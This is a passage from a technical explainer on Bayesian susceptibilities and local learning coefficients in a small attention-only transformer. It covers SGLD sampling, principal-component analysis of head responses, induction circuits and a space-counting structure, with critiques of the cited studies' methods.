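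$$\langle\phi\rangle_h = \frac{\int \phi(w)\,e^{-n\beta L^h(w)}\,\pi(w)\,dw}{\int e^{-n\beta L^h(w)}\,\pi(w)\,dw}$$

Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor $-n\beta\,\Delta L(w)$. At $h=0$, the change in the numerator therefore contributes $-n\beta\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle$, and the change in the denominator contributes $+n\beta\langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle$. Dividing the sum by $n\beta$ gives

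$$\chi = -\big(\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle - \langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\big) = -\operatorname{Cov}[\phi,\,\Delta L]$$

Every average on the right-hand side is computed using the original data. A researcher can therefore sample weights around the trained model, measure their losses on any number of texts, and use the same samples to calculate the response to each shift. Physicists know the identity as the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, and Bayesian statisticians had their own versions of it before Baker and colleagues applied it to attention heads. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses the same identity to correct biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

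This takes much less computation than retraining. Baker and colleagues draw about 164,000 tokens from a dataset for some of their analyses. At six hours per training run, retraining the sixteen-head model once for each token would take nearly a million hours on one A100 processor. Even then, the effect of a single token would probably be too small to distinguish from random differences between runs.

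The size of a susceptibility depends on how far the new text is from the training data. Text distributed exactly like the training data gives zero for every head, and very unusual text can give large values for all of them. Baker and colleagues therefore warn against drawing strong conclusions from differences in size between datasets. Comparing heads on the same dataset avoids this problem.

### One token at a time

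The shift can also go towards a single token $y$ in its context $x$. With $\ell_{xy}(w) = -\log p(y\mid x,w)$ for the loss on that token, the per-token susceptibility of head $C$ is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L\big]$$

Since a covariance is linear, the susceptibility for a whole dataset is the average of the values for its tokens.

Suppose the earlier example continues: "Captain Morvath sailed at dawn, and the crew cheered Morvath loudly". An induction head rightly promotes the second "vath", but then wrongly promotes "sailed", which makes "loudly" less likely. Four invented draws of the head's weights, from least to most damaged, could give these losses in nats:

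| Draw | Rise in average loss | Loss on "vath" minus average loss | Loss on "loudly" minus average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | −1.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −1.3 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.06 | −1.1 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.08 | −0.9 | 1.7 |

The covariance for "vath" is 0.005, so its susceptibility is −0.005. For "loudly", the covariance is −0.0025 and the susceptibility is +0.0025. Susceptibility is negative for a continuation that the head promotes, because changes that damage the head also make that token less likely, and positive for one that the head suppresses. Baker and colleagues call these cases expression and suppression.

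They read the signs only after standardising, which means subtracting each head's average over the sampled tokens and dividing by the standard deviation. They do this because the formula splits into $-\operatorname{Cov}[\phi_C,\ell_{xy}]$, which depends on the token, and $+\operatorname{Cov}[\phi_C,L]$, which is the same for every token. Subtracting the average removes the second term, but it also makes the labels relative to the head's average. If damage to a head raised the loss on every token, the tokens whose loss rose least would still come out positive, and calling them "suppressed" would be misleading.

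The same token can have positive or negative values for the same head, depending on how it is used. In scientific papers, the values of the token "to" for head 0:0 are mostly positive when it is an English word and negative when it is part of a LaTeX command, as in "N \to \infty". The distribution of these values has two separate peaks, which a dataset average would not show.

In practice the estimate is not quite a covariance. Baker and colleagues take $\langle\phi_C\rangle$ and the average of the product from samples in which only the head varies, but they take the remaining average from samples in which all the weights vary. With $\Delta = \ell_{xy}-L$, this amounts to

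$$-\operatorname{Cov}_C[\phi_C,\Delta] \;+\; \langle\phi_C\rangle_C\,\big(\langle\Delta\rangle_{\text{all}} - \langle\Delta\rangle_C\big)$$

The second term can be large enough to change the sign of the estimate. In the table, the average rise in loss is 0.05 and the average of $\Delta$ for "vath" is −1.2. If the average of $\Delta$ were −0.8 when all the weights vary, the extra term would be 0.05 × 0.4 = +0.02, and the estimate for "vath" would change from −0.005 to +0.015. Standardising doesn't remove this term, because it differs from token to token. Since $\langle\Delta\rangle_{\text{all}}$ is the same for every head, the term tends to shift all heads' values for a token in the same direction. A token that the whole model predicts well, but only with finely tuned weights, may therefore look as if every head suppresses it.

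### An example with one weight

A model with a single weight shows what the covariance responds to. The example is an illustration and does not come from Baker and colleagues. Let the weight $v$ be zero after training, let the average loss be $v^2/2$, and let the loss on one token be $a\,v + c\,v^2/2$, leaving out constants. The slope $a$ shows how the token's loss changes when the weight moves one way, and $c$ is its curvature. The average loss has a curvature of 1. If the posterior is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2$, then

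$$\chi = -\operatorname{Cov}\!\left[\tfrac{1}{2}v^2,\; a\,v+\tfrac{1}{2}(c-1)v^2\right] = -\tfrac{1}{4}(c-1)\operatorname{Var}(v^2) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(c-1)\,s^4$$

The slope drops out because $v^2$ and $v$ have zero covariance under a symmetric distribution, and the last step uses $\operatorname{Var}(v^2)=2s^4$. With $s^2 = 0.01$, a token with $c=3$ has a susceptibility of −0.0001. A token with $c=-1$, which becomes more likely whichever way the weight moves, has a susceptibility of +0.0001. A token with $c=1$ has a susceptibility of zero, even if its slope is steep.

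A token counts as promoted if its loss curves more sharply than the average loss. The trained weight is then close to a value that this token depends on. But a token with $c=0.5$ and no slope counts as suppressed, even though moving the weight at all makes the token less likely.

Calculating the effect of the shift directly gives the same result. If the posterior has no artificial pull, then $n\beta = 1/s^2$. Mixing in a share $h$ of the token changes the curvature of the loss to $1+h(c-1)$ and the variance of the weight to $s^2/(1+h(c-1))$. The slope also moves the centre of the distribution by about $-ha$, but this adds only a term in $h^2$ because the average loss is flat at its minimum. The rate of change of $\langle v^2/2\rangle$ at $h=0$ is therefore $-(c-1)s^2/2$, and dividing by $n\beta$ gives the formula above. More text containing a promoted token would reduce the variance of the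 weight.

The slope returns once the average loss is lopsided. If it contains an extra term $\alpha v^3/6$, a general formula from Elliott and Murfet reduces, to leading order, to

$$\chi \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(c-1-a\alpha)\,s^4$$

When $\alpha$ is positive, the loss rises more gently to the left, so the weight moves further left. A token whose loss falls to the left then tends to become more likely when the average loss is high, so it looks suppressed.

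Elliott and Murfet think the responses are informative because of this cubic part. They argue that the curvature part carries no structural information because it averages to zero over the data, and they take the patterns that Baker and colleagues found as direct evidence of cubic terms. These claims seem too strong. The tokens with $c=3$ and $c=-1$ have opposite susceptibilities even in a model with no cubic term, and a quantity that averages to zero can still separate one kind of token from another.

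### The local learning coefficient

The same samples also give a measure of how tightly the loss constrains a model's weights. Consider all the weights near $w^*$ whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the trained model's, and let $\operatorname{vol}(\epsilon)$ be the volume they fill. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^\lambda$. The exponent is the local learning coefficient:

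$$\lambda(w^*) = -\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\,\log_2\frac{\operatorname{vol}(\epsilon/2)}{\operatorname{vol}(\epsilon)}$$

For one weight with loss $v^2/2$, the allowed values lie between $-\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, so the volume shrinks like $\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. A loss of $v^4$ gives $\lambda = 1/4$, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. If the loss curves upwards in all $d$ directions, $\lambda = d/2$. Neural networks usually have values much lower than this because changes in one weight can cancel changes in another. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of the loss $(u+v)^2$, which has two weights but a coefficient of only $1/2$.

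Nobody can measure the volume directly in a model with millions of weights, so researchers estimate the coefficient from the average rise in loss under the local posterior:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big[\langle L\rangle - L(w^*)\big]$$

Wang and colleagues introduced a refined version that lets only one component's weights vary, measures the loss on one dataset, or does both. For a head on the training data, the estimate is $n\beta\langle\phi_C\rangle$, where $\langle\phi_C\rangle$ is the average increase in loss when the head's weights are moved. If that average is 0.4 nats and $n\beta=30$, the estimate is 12.

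The artificial pull lowers the estimate. For a loss that is quadratic near $w^*$, with curvatures $\mu_i$, a formula in Ji and colleagues becomes

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{n\beta\,\mu_i}{n\beta\,\mu_i+\gamma}$$

The estimate is a soft count of the steep directions, in which steeper directions add more. With the settings that Baker and colleagues use, a direction of curvature 100 adds 0.45, close to the ideal 0.5, while one of curvature 10 adds 0.25 and one of curvature 1 adds 0.05.

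Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the refined coefficient, which is close but not exact. In the example with one weight and no artificial pull, $\lambda$ is $1/2$ both before and after the shift, because a single curved direction always contributes $1/2$. But the susceptibility is zero only if $c=1$. The mismatch arises because the refined coefficient after a shift measures the rise in loss on the shifted data, while $\phi_C$ still measures it on the original data.

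When two solutions have the same loss, the Bayesian posterior favours the one with the lower coefficient $\lambda$. Wang and Murfet tested whether this matters for learning with transformers trained to classify strings of brackets. Two algorithms fit the training data perfectly. One checks that the brackets nest correctly, and the other checks only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example would change the coefficient of each solution, then reweighted the data to raise one of the coefficients. After retraining, the share of models using each algorithm changed. Using the coefficient to predict this change assumes that ordinary training favours the same solutions as the posterior, which they acknowledge nobody has proved.

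### How this differs from an influence function

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. In its classical form, the effect on a quantity $\phi$ is

$$-\nabla\phi(w^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(w^*)$$

where $H$ is now the full matrix of second derivatives of the average loss and $\ell$ is the loss on the example. The Bayesian form replaces this with a covariance, which still exists when $H$ has no inverse. If the observable is the loss on a test token, the susceptibility to a training token is $-\operatorname{Cov}[\ell_{\text{test}},\ell_{\text{train}}]$, so the Bayesian influence function is a special case of a susceptibility.

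When the observable is the average loss, the covariance depends on the curvature of each token's loss rather than its slope. In the one-weight model, two tokens with slopes $a_1, a_2$ and curvatures $c_1, c_2$ have the covariance $a_1a_2s^2 + c_1c_2s^4/2$, so the slopes dominate for small $s$. But the average loss has no slope at its minimum, so a classical influence function would give zero for every token, and only the smaller terms in $s^4$ remain. Researchers can use an influence function to find which training text affects a prediction, and the susceptibility of a head to find which text affects how tightly the loss constrains that head's weights. Estimating the susceptibility may require more careful sampling because the signal is smaller.

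### Sampling by noisy gradient steps

To draw weights from the local posterior, Baker and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary training with added noise. In its standard form, one step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w_t)+\gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\Big] + \eta_t$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on a random batch of texts and $\eta_t$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\varepsilon$. The gradient moves the weights towards a lower loss, the second term pulls them back towards $w^*$, and the noise keeps them from settling. To sample one head, the procedure updates only that head's weights. At each draw, the researcher records the average loss and the losses on the texts of interest, then computes their covariance.

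Baker and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and ran four chains, each a separate sequence of steps. For whole datasets they took 200 draws with batches of 64 texts, and for single tokens 100 draws with batches of 16. With these settings, the draws are far from independent. Each step removes 15 per cent of a weight's distance from $w^*$ (0.0005 × 300), so if the loss does not depend on a weight and every step counts as a draw, consecutive draws of that weight have a correlation of about 0.85. In directions where the curvature exceeds about 120, steps of this size overshoot the minimum by more each time.

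The dataset measurements covered 29 snapshots of the training run and took ten A100 processors about 20 hours each. The per-token measurements took sixteen processors 50 hours each for four trained copies of the model. That is about 200 processor-hours per copy, more than thirty times the compute needed to train it. The method uses little compute only compared with retraining the model for every shift in the data, and the compute it needs grows with the number of components.

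### Checks on the estimates

A dataset's susceptibility is the average of its tokens' values, so the two kinds of measurement should agree up to a scale factor. For the dataset measurements, Baker and colleagues used a mixture containing 10 per cent new text, which makes $\Delta L$, and therefore $\chi$, a tenth of its full size, so the averaged per-token values should be ten times as large as the dataset values. Across all heads and datasets, the correlation between the two was 0.958 and the fitted slope was 9.79, compared with the predicted 10.

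This is good evidence that sampling noise is small relative to the signal, because the two measurements used different numbers of draws and different batch sizes. It doesn't rule out an error that affects both, such as a sampler that explores the wrong region. It also doesn't test whether Baker and colleagues interpret the signs correctly.

The agreement lets them trace a dataset's response to particular tokens. On program code, head 0:1 had a much more negative susceptibility than the other heads. They compared it with head 0:0 and found that the space token contributed most of the negative total for both, averaging −1.89 for 0:1 and −1.49 for 0:0. This difference accounted for about a third of the gap between the two heads' negative totals. Because code contains many spaces, a head that responds strongly to them will stand out.

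Other comparisons weaken the case for using susceptibilities to say that a head "promotes" or "suppresses" a continuation. Baker and colleagues compared per-token susceptibilities with the change in loss after zero ablation, for two heads on code and on mathematics problems, and found almost no correlation. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities give information that ablation doesn't. But if a head promotes a continuation, removing the head should usually make that continuation less likely, so some correlation would have supported the use of these words. They also found no simple relation between susceptibilities and the direct effects of components on the logits. Ablation makes one large change and SGLD makes many small ones, so their results can differ without either being wrong. Still, a negative susceptibility alone doesn't show that a head writes the right token into the residual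 stream.

Baker and colleagues regard sampling quality as the method's main limitation. They write that the effect of the SGLD settings on susceptibilities "remains poorly understood", and that averaging over several chains only partly makes up for the correlation between draws. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, prove that their susceptibility estimators approach the true values as the number of data points grows, but more data doesn't make a short SGLD chain explore the posterior properly.

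Ji and colleagues, who work outside the group that developed susceptibilities, show how badly SGLD can fail at some settings. In Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, the standard pull towards $w^*$ let SGLD move each weight by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions. When they made the pull strong enough to preserve the predictions, the draws reflected little except the pull. They tested the local learning coefficient in a much larger model, so their result doesn't show that the draws for the sixteen-head model went too far. But susceptibilities depend on the same kind of draws, and in the simulated magnet a real wall can vanish from the covariances at the wrong temperature.

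Each component also needs its own sampling run, because $\phi_C$ keeps everything outside the component fixed. For the sixteen-head model that means sixteen runs, plus one in which all the weights vary.

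## Decomposing the response matrix

Those seventeen sampling runs give sixteen numbers for every token measured, one for each head. A single number is hard to interpret, partly because its size depends on how unusual the token is. Baker and colleagues therefore look at how the numbers vary together, assuming that heads which respond alike to thousands of different tokens take part in the same computation. As Wang, Baker and colleagues point out in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), biologists find related genes in much the same way, by exposing cells to many conditions and grouping the genes whose activity rises and falls together. Researchers name the resulting groups only after the calculation.

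### Building and standardising the matrix

Baker and colleagues draw 20,000 tokens at random, each in its context, from each dataset. The datasets are parts of the Pile, such as program code, patents, legal opinions and mathematics problems. They build a separate matrix for each layer, with a row for each token and a column for each of the layer's eight heads. With the thirteen datasets that Wang, Baker and colleagues use, each matrix has 260,000 rows.

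Taking the same number of tokens from each dataset changes the mix of text. Web pages from Common Crawl make up about 18 per cent of the Pile but supply only one row in thirteen (just under 8 per cent). Mathematics problems supply just as many rows. The result therefore describes how heads respond to this mix, not the one the model was trained on.

The next step is to standardise each column. For token $i$ and head $j$, the entry becomes

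$$X_{ij} = \frac{\chi_{ij} - \bar\chi_j}{s_j}$$

where $\bar\chi_j$ is the head's average over all the tokens and $s_j$ its standard deviation. Besides removing the part that is the same for every token, this keeps heads with large susceptibilities from dominating the analysis. The drawback is that a head that barely responds to anything then counts as much as one that responds strongly, and its sampling noise grows along with its signal.

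### What singular value decomposition returns

Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

$$X = \sum_\alpha \sigma_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^{\top}$$

The vector $u_\alpha$ has one entry per token, and $v_\alpha$ has one entry per head. The vectors $u_\alpha$ are orthonormal, as are the vectors $v_\alpha$. The singular values $\sigma_\alpha$ are positive and in decreasing order. Each pair $(u_\alpha, v_\alpha)$ is a principal component. The entries of $v_\alpha$ are its loadings on the heads, and the entries of $\sigma_\alpha u_\alpha$ are the token scores. The component's share of the variance is $\sigma_\alpha^2$ divided by the sum of all squared singular values.

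PC1 is the component with the largest singular value. It approximates the matrix as closely as any product of one column of scores and one row of loadings can. PC2 does the same for what remains after subtracting PC1, and so on. A matrix with eight columns has at most eight components.

A small matrix makes this concrete. The numbers are made up for illustration and come from none of the studies. Each row is a token and each column a head:

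$$\begin{pmatrix} 2&2&4&4\\ -4&-4&-2&-2\\ 4&4&2&2\\ -2&-2&-4&-4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3&3&3&3\\ -3&-3&-3&-3\\ 3&3&3&3\\ -3&-3&-3&-3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1&-1&1&1\\ -1&-1&1&1\\ 1&1&-1&-1\\ 1&1&-1&-1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every column already has mean zero and the same spread, so standardising would only divide the whole matrix by one number. PC1 is the part that all four heads share. Its squared entries sum to 144, out of 160 for the full matrix, so it accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. PC2 contrasts heads 1 and 2 with heads 3 and 4, and its squared entries sum to 16, the other 10 per cent. In the notation above, $\sigma_1 = 12$ and $\sigma_2 = 4$, with $v_1 = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $v_2 = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$.

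Every value in the top row is positive, so by sign alone all four heads suppress that token. Heads 1 and 2 still fall on the expressing side of PC2 because their values are 1 below the row's average. PC2 describes how a head differs from the other heads on a token, so a head can be on the expressing side without having any negative values there.

The signs of the loadings have no meaning on their own either, because multiplying both $u_2$ and $v_2$ by −1 leaves their product unchanged. Only the product of a head's loading and a token's score has a meaningful sign.

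The same matrix shows why standardising matters. If head 1's susceptibilities were ten times larger, its column would contain 97 per cent of the variance. PC1 would then describe almost only head 1, with loadings about a tenth as large on the other heads, even though the correlations between the heads would be unchanged.

Wang and Murfet interpret each component as a link between data and model. Suppose the training data gave more weight to the tokens in rows 3 and 4 and less to those in rows 1 and 2, in proportion to $u_2 = (-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The predicted response of the four heads is

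$$X^{\top}u_2 = \sigma_2 v_2 = (2,\,2,\,-2,\,-2)$$

Every column averages zero, so the entries of $u_2$ add up to zero, and the shift takes as much weight from some tokens as it gives to others. The smallest reweighting that moves the heads by one unit along $v_\alpha$ is $u_\alpha/\sigma_\alpha$, so weak components need large changes in the data. In the example, a change along PC2 takes three times as much reweighting as an equal change along PC1.

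Wang and Murfet used this method to speed up and delay the induction circuit. They reweighted tokens according to their scores on PC2 of the sixteen-head model.

### Modes of the data

Any table of numbers has principal components, including a table of noise. Baker and colleagues therefore need a reason to expect that the components correspond to something in the text. They take it from Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, who apply singular value decomposition to language itself. Imagine a huge matrix that contains the probability $q(y\mid x)$ of every continuation $y$ after every context $x$. With each context weighted by its frequency, the decomposition gives

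$$q(y\mid x) = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, a_\alpha(x)\, b_\alpha(y)$$

Each term is a mode, which pairs certain contexts with certain continuations. In the simplest case, a context and a continuation occur only with each other, so they form their own mode, and $s_\alpha$ is the square root of the context's frequency. If the context makes up 1 per cent of the text, $s_\alpha$ is 0.1.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker et al., 2026) describes a less trivial case. After a full stop, a text may continue with a capitalised word or a new line. Suppose prose continues with a capitalised word 90% of the time, lists continue with a new line 90% of the time, and the two contexts are equally common. One mode gives each continuation its average probability, 0.5, in both contexts. A contrast mode adds 0.4 to the capitalised word and subtracts 0.4 from the new line in prose, and does the opposite in lists.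 The contrast mode would contribute nothing in a context where both continuations were equally likely.

If a shift in the data is a mixture of modes, a head's response to the shift is the same mixture of its responses to the modes. This follows from the covariance formula, because a covariance is linear. Let $c_{d\alpha}$ be the amount of mode $\alpha$ in shift $d$, and $p_{\alpha j}$ the susceptibility of head $j$ to that mode. Then

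$$X_{dj} = \sum_\alpha c_{d\alpha}\,p_{\alpha j}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad X = CP$$

The table $C$ connects shifts with patterns in the text and doesn't depend on the model. The table $P$ connects those patterns with heads. Strictly, the sum runs over pairs that combine the contexts of one mode with the continuations of another. A head that has learned nothing about a mode should have near-zero susceptibility to it. Gordon and colleagues expect tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons to have similar rows in $X$.

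Nobody can measure $C$ or $P$ for real text, because that would require the full probability distribution of the language. The derivation also assumes that a shift changes what follows a context without changing how often the context occurs, but a shift towards program code changes both.

A harder problem is that $X$ doesn't determine its factors. The four-by-four matrix also equals

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2&0\\ 0&-2\\ 0&2\\ -2&0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&2&2\\ 2&2&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

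In this version, every token follows one of two patterns, and each pattern involves all four heads to different degrees. There is no shared part. Singular value decomposition finds a shared part and a contrast because it requires components to be orthogonal, but patterns in language need not be orthogonal. Both versions reproduce the matrix exactly, so we could not choose between them by collecting more data of the same kind. Baker and colleagues therefore claim to recover only combinations of modes, or a coarse version of them, and they could hardly recover more from their eight columns.

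### The three largest components

In both layers, one component has nearly all of the variance:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 95.34% | 99.14% |
| PC2 | 1.83% | 0.39% |
| PC3 | 0.73% | 0.11% |
| The other five together | 2.10% | 0.36% |
| PC2 as a share of what PC1 leaves | 39% | 45% |

To find out what a component pairs, Baker and colleagues rank the tokens by score and count how many at each end belong to each of six kinds: word starts, word parts, word endings, induction patterns, spacing and closing brackets. In a later version of the analysis, by Wang, Baker and colleagues, word starts make up 30.2 per cent of the 1 per cent of tokens with the most negative PC1 scores. Such a figure has to be compared with how common each kind is overall, which Baker and colleagues also report.

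The kinds can overlap. In "the crew cheered Morvath.", the final "vath" is a word ending because a full stop follows it, and it is also an induction pattern if "Morvath" occurred earlier.

**PC1 reflects word segmentation and involves all the heads.** Within each layer, its loadings are about the same for every head. Its scores are mostly positive for word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets, and mostly negative for word starts and spaces. Baker and colleagues conclude that the strongest pattern in the responses comes from the model having learned where words begin and end.

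A token can have a positive susceptibility for every head even if not every head works against it. The tokenizer splits "wavelength" into "wa", "vel" and "ength", and "ength" has one of the largest positive susceptibilities for several heads. It would be strange if so many heads worked against an ending that is nearly certain. In the one-weight model described earlier, a token whose loss doesn't depend on the weight also has a positive susceptibility, because adding more of it dilutes the text that does constrain the weight. This would make susceptibilities positive for every head on word endings that the model can predict without precise attention. Predictability in general can't be the whole explanation, though, since Baker and colleagues found hardly any correlation between a token's susceptibility and its ordinary loss.

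PC1's share of the variance may also be inflated. If every pair of heads in a layer had the same correlation $r$, PC1 would explain $(1+7r)/8$ of the variance. Under that assumption, the reported shares correspond to correlations of about 0.95 in layer 0 and 0.99 in layer 1, which are surprisingly high for heads with such different jobs. Part of this correlation may come from the extra term in the estimates, which tends to shift a token's values for all heads in the same direction. Taking every average from the single head's samples would remove the term, and comparing PC1 before and after would show how much of it was due to the term.

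**PC2 separates induction patterns from word endings, and the induction circuit from the other heads.** Word endings have positive scores and induction patterns have negative scores. The heads with positive loadings are 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 in layer 0, and 1:6 and 1:7 in layer 1. Baker and colleagues count these five heads as the induction circuit. All the other heads have negative loadings. A positive loading times a negative score lowers the susceptibility, so relative to PC1 these five heads express induction patterns and the rest suppress them. The reverse is true for word endings.

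This is the method's most impressive result, because the calculation used no information about induction yet divided the heads the same way that Hoogland and colleagues and others had using attention scores and ablations. If PC1 is uniform, PC2 must have both positive and negative loadings, and there are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups. A random division would separate the two induction heads from the other six about once in 127 times, and would separate the three layer 0 heads from the rest equally rarely.

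The words "express" and "suppress" need the same care here as in the four-by-four example. In layer 1, a typical score on PC1 is about sixteen times as large as one on PC2 (the square root of 99.14/0.39), so for most tokens PC2 is too weak to change the sign of a head's value. On patents, Baker and colleagues compared the susceptibilities for induction patterns with those for all tokens. The values of the multigram heads in layer 1 moved in the positive direction, as expected, but so did those of 1:6, one of the two induction heads, to a lesser extent. This means that 1:6 suppresses induction patterns less than its neighbours do, but it doesn't show that 1:6 expresses them.

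A separate measurement is consistent with the account of the multigram heads. Susceptibilities rise with context length, and from about the tenth token onwards they rise fastest for heads 1:0 to 1:5. Longer contexts contain more repeated pairs, so this rise is expected for heads that suppress induction patterns. Baker and colleagues don't think this fully explains it.

**PC3 pairs brackets with a set of heads**, though Baker and colleagues say the match is less clear than for PC2. Closing brackets are at the negative end in both layers, but the other scores differ between layers. Five heads stand out with positive loadings. Removing any of three of them, 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5, harms the prediction of closing brackets. The role of a fourth, 1:4, is uncertain. It seems to specialise in verb-particle phrases and in pairs such as "://" and a later "/", which could loosely count as brackets.

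Another reason for doubt is that PC3 in layer 1 accounts for 0.11 per cent of the variance, close to the 0.07 per cent average of the next five components. When singular values are this close, a little noise can mix the corresponding components, and another equally good analysis might distribute the same heads differently among them.

### Other training runs, tokens and snapshots

If PC2 reflected some accident of one training run, it should look different in the other three copies of the model. The numbers of the heads do change from copy to copy:

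| Training run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

In all four runs, the heads with positive loadings on PC2 are the ones in that run's row. This is much stronger evidence than the original result, because a chance division would have to fall in the right place eight times, twice in each run. The current-token head, whose place in the induction circuit is disputed, falls on the same side as the previous-token heads in every run. But the runs share an architecture, a dataset, a tokenizer and a sampling procedure, so they can't rule out an effect of any of these.

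Baker and colleagues also drew the 20,000 tokens per dataset ten times and repeated the decomposition for each draw. The loadings and the mix of tokens varied little. This check measures sensitivity to the choice of tokens, but not to noise from the sampled weights.

A third analysis used the separate measurements on whole datasets at 29 snapshots of training. Each combination of a dataset and a snapshot has a row, and all sixteen heads are columns of one matrix. The three largest components have 85.78, 10.76 and 1.63 per cent of the variance:

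- PC1 again loads on all heads.
- PC2 has a strong positive loading on 0:1 and negative loadings on 1:0 to 1:5, the multigram heads of layer 1.
- PC3 has positive loadings on 0:0 and 0:5, and negative ones on 0:2, 0:7 and, most strongly, the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7.

In layer 1, the multigram heads and the induction heads fall on different components, which confirms that the two groups respond differently. Baker and colleagues see broad agreement with the analysis of single tokens, but the agreement is poor for layer 0. The previous-token head 0:1 appears on PC2 and the induction heads on PC3, 0:4 has no prominent loading on either, and 0:5 has the opposite sign to the induction heads. This analysis alone would have revealed two groups of heads in layer 1 but not the five-head circuit.

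*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), a paper from outside the group, questions what such checks can establish. It points out that a susceptibility is an average over sampled weights near one snapshot, and that the framework does not test whether the response is reproducible when training actually continues. To test this, a researcher would continue training several times from the same snapshot and compare the variation among the continuations with the differences between snapshots. The four training runs provide only partial evidence, since each began from a different random start. Wang and Murfet's retraining experiments come closer to such a test, because the predicted response to a change in the data could have failed to appear.

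### Following the responses through training

Wang, Baker and colleagues applied the same measurements to single tokens at training steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, with all sixteen heads in one matrix. PC1 explained 98.81 per cent of the variance at step 900 and 95.19 per cent at step 49,900. The variance outside PC1, which distinguishes one head from another, therefore grew fourfold, from 1.19 to 4.81 per cent. At step 49,900, PC2 explained 2.62 per cent and PC3 0.58 per cent.

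They could also date the formation of the induction circuit. Until about step 2,000, the average susceptibility for induction patterns was small and negative in both layers. It then rose slowly, and faster from some time before step 10,000. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, PC2's share of the variance among induction patterns went from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent. Two older measurements on the same model give similar dates, though the three methods have little in common. Prefix-matching scores changed mostly between steps 8,500 and 17,500. The composition between previous-token and induction heads grew gradually from about step 2,000 and then faster from about step 8,500. The slow early rise in susceptibility matches the composition of the weights better than it matches the attention scores.

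A rising average means that the typical head was moving towards suppressing these tokens. Wang, Baker and colleagues attribute this to the induction circuit expressing induction patterns while the rest of the network tends to suppress them.

Joining the two layers changes PC2, however. Its loadings are broadly positive in layer 0 and negative in layer 1, so it largely contrasts the two layers. The heads of the induction circuit still stand out within their own layers. The previous-token and current-token heads have the largest positive loadings in layer 0, and the induction heads have the negative loadings closest to zero in layer 1. The same is true of the other three training runs. But the five heads no longer share a sign. In the separate analyses, the three heads in layer 0 were connected with the two in layer 1 because both groups paired with the same kinds of token. This matters for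 whether PC2 should be called a circuit.

Wang, Baker and colleagues used UMAP to look for structure beyond the first few components. UMAP plots high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together. Here each token is a point whose original coordinates are its sixteen susceptibilities. The plot shows a long, thin body that extends along PC1 and thickens along PC2 as the induction circuit forms.

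The drawing also showed a structure that nobody had looked for. By step 9,000, a group of spaces had separated from the main body, and by the end of training it had become a fin on one side. The fin consists of spaces and similar characters that follow other spaces. Tokens further out along it tend to have more spaces before them, up to several hundred. Wang, Baker and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to count spaces, perhaps with many heads at once, but they can't yet explain how.

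The fin is invisible in a plot of PC1, PC2 and PC3, although together these account for more than 98 per cent of the variance, so whatever separates it from other tokens must be in PC4 or beyond. A distinct streak of numbers appears only in PC5. A component's share of the variance is therefore a poor guide to whether it is meaningful. Gordon and colleagues subtract each token's average over all heads, then group tokens by clustering instead of using principal components. In the four-by-four example, this subtraction would remove PC1 entirely, and the contrast between the two pairs of heads would account for all of the remaining variance.

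UMAP can produce groups that don't exist in the original space, and it distorts distances. Wang, Baker and colleagues therefore varied the number of neighbours it uses from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and ignored anything that didn't appear in every plot. The fin appeared in all of them. It also appears in all four training runs, though it didn't always develop the same way. In the second run the space tokens broke away from the body much as in the first, but in the third and fourth they did not. The tokenizer probably makes the fin more prominent, because it keeps many spaces as separate tokens.

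Changing the training data gives better evidence that the fin reflects how the model develops. Wang and Murfet altered the training text to stunt the fin, and in another experiment they made the model grow a similar fin for brackets.

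## Whether the methods find n-gram circuits

The methods described so far give fairly consistent results for induction heads, but researchers knew what an induction head should do before they looked for one. N-gram heads are a harder test of the methods. An induction head treats all repeated tokens alike, so researchers can identify it with a single score on repeated random tokens. An n-gram head may attend one place back to "Chamber" when helping to predict "Commerce", and six places back to "prevent" when helping to predict "from". Random tokens contain neither phrase, so the test for induction heads gives an n-gram head nothing to respond to.

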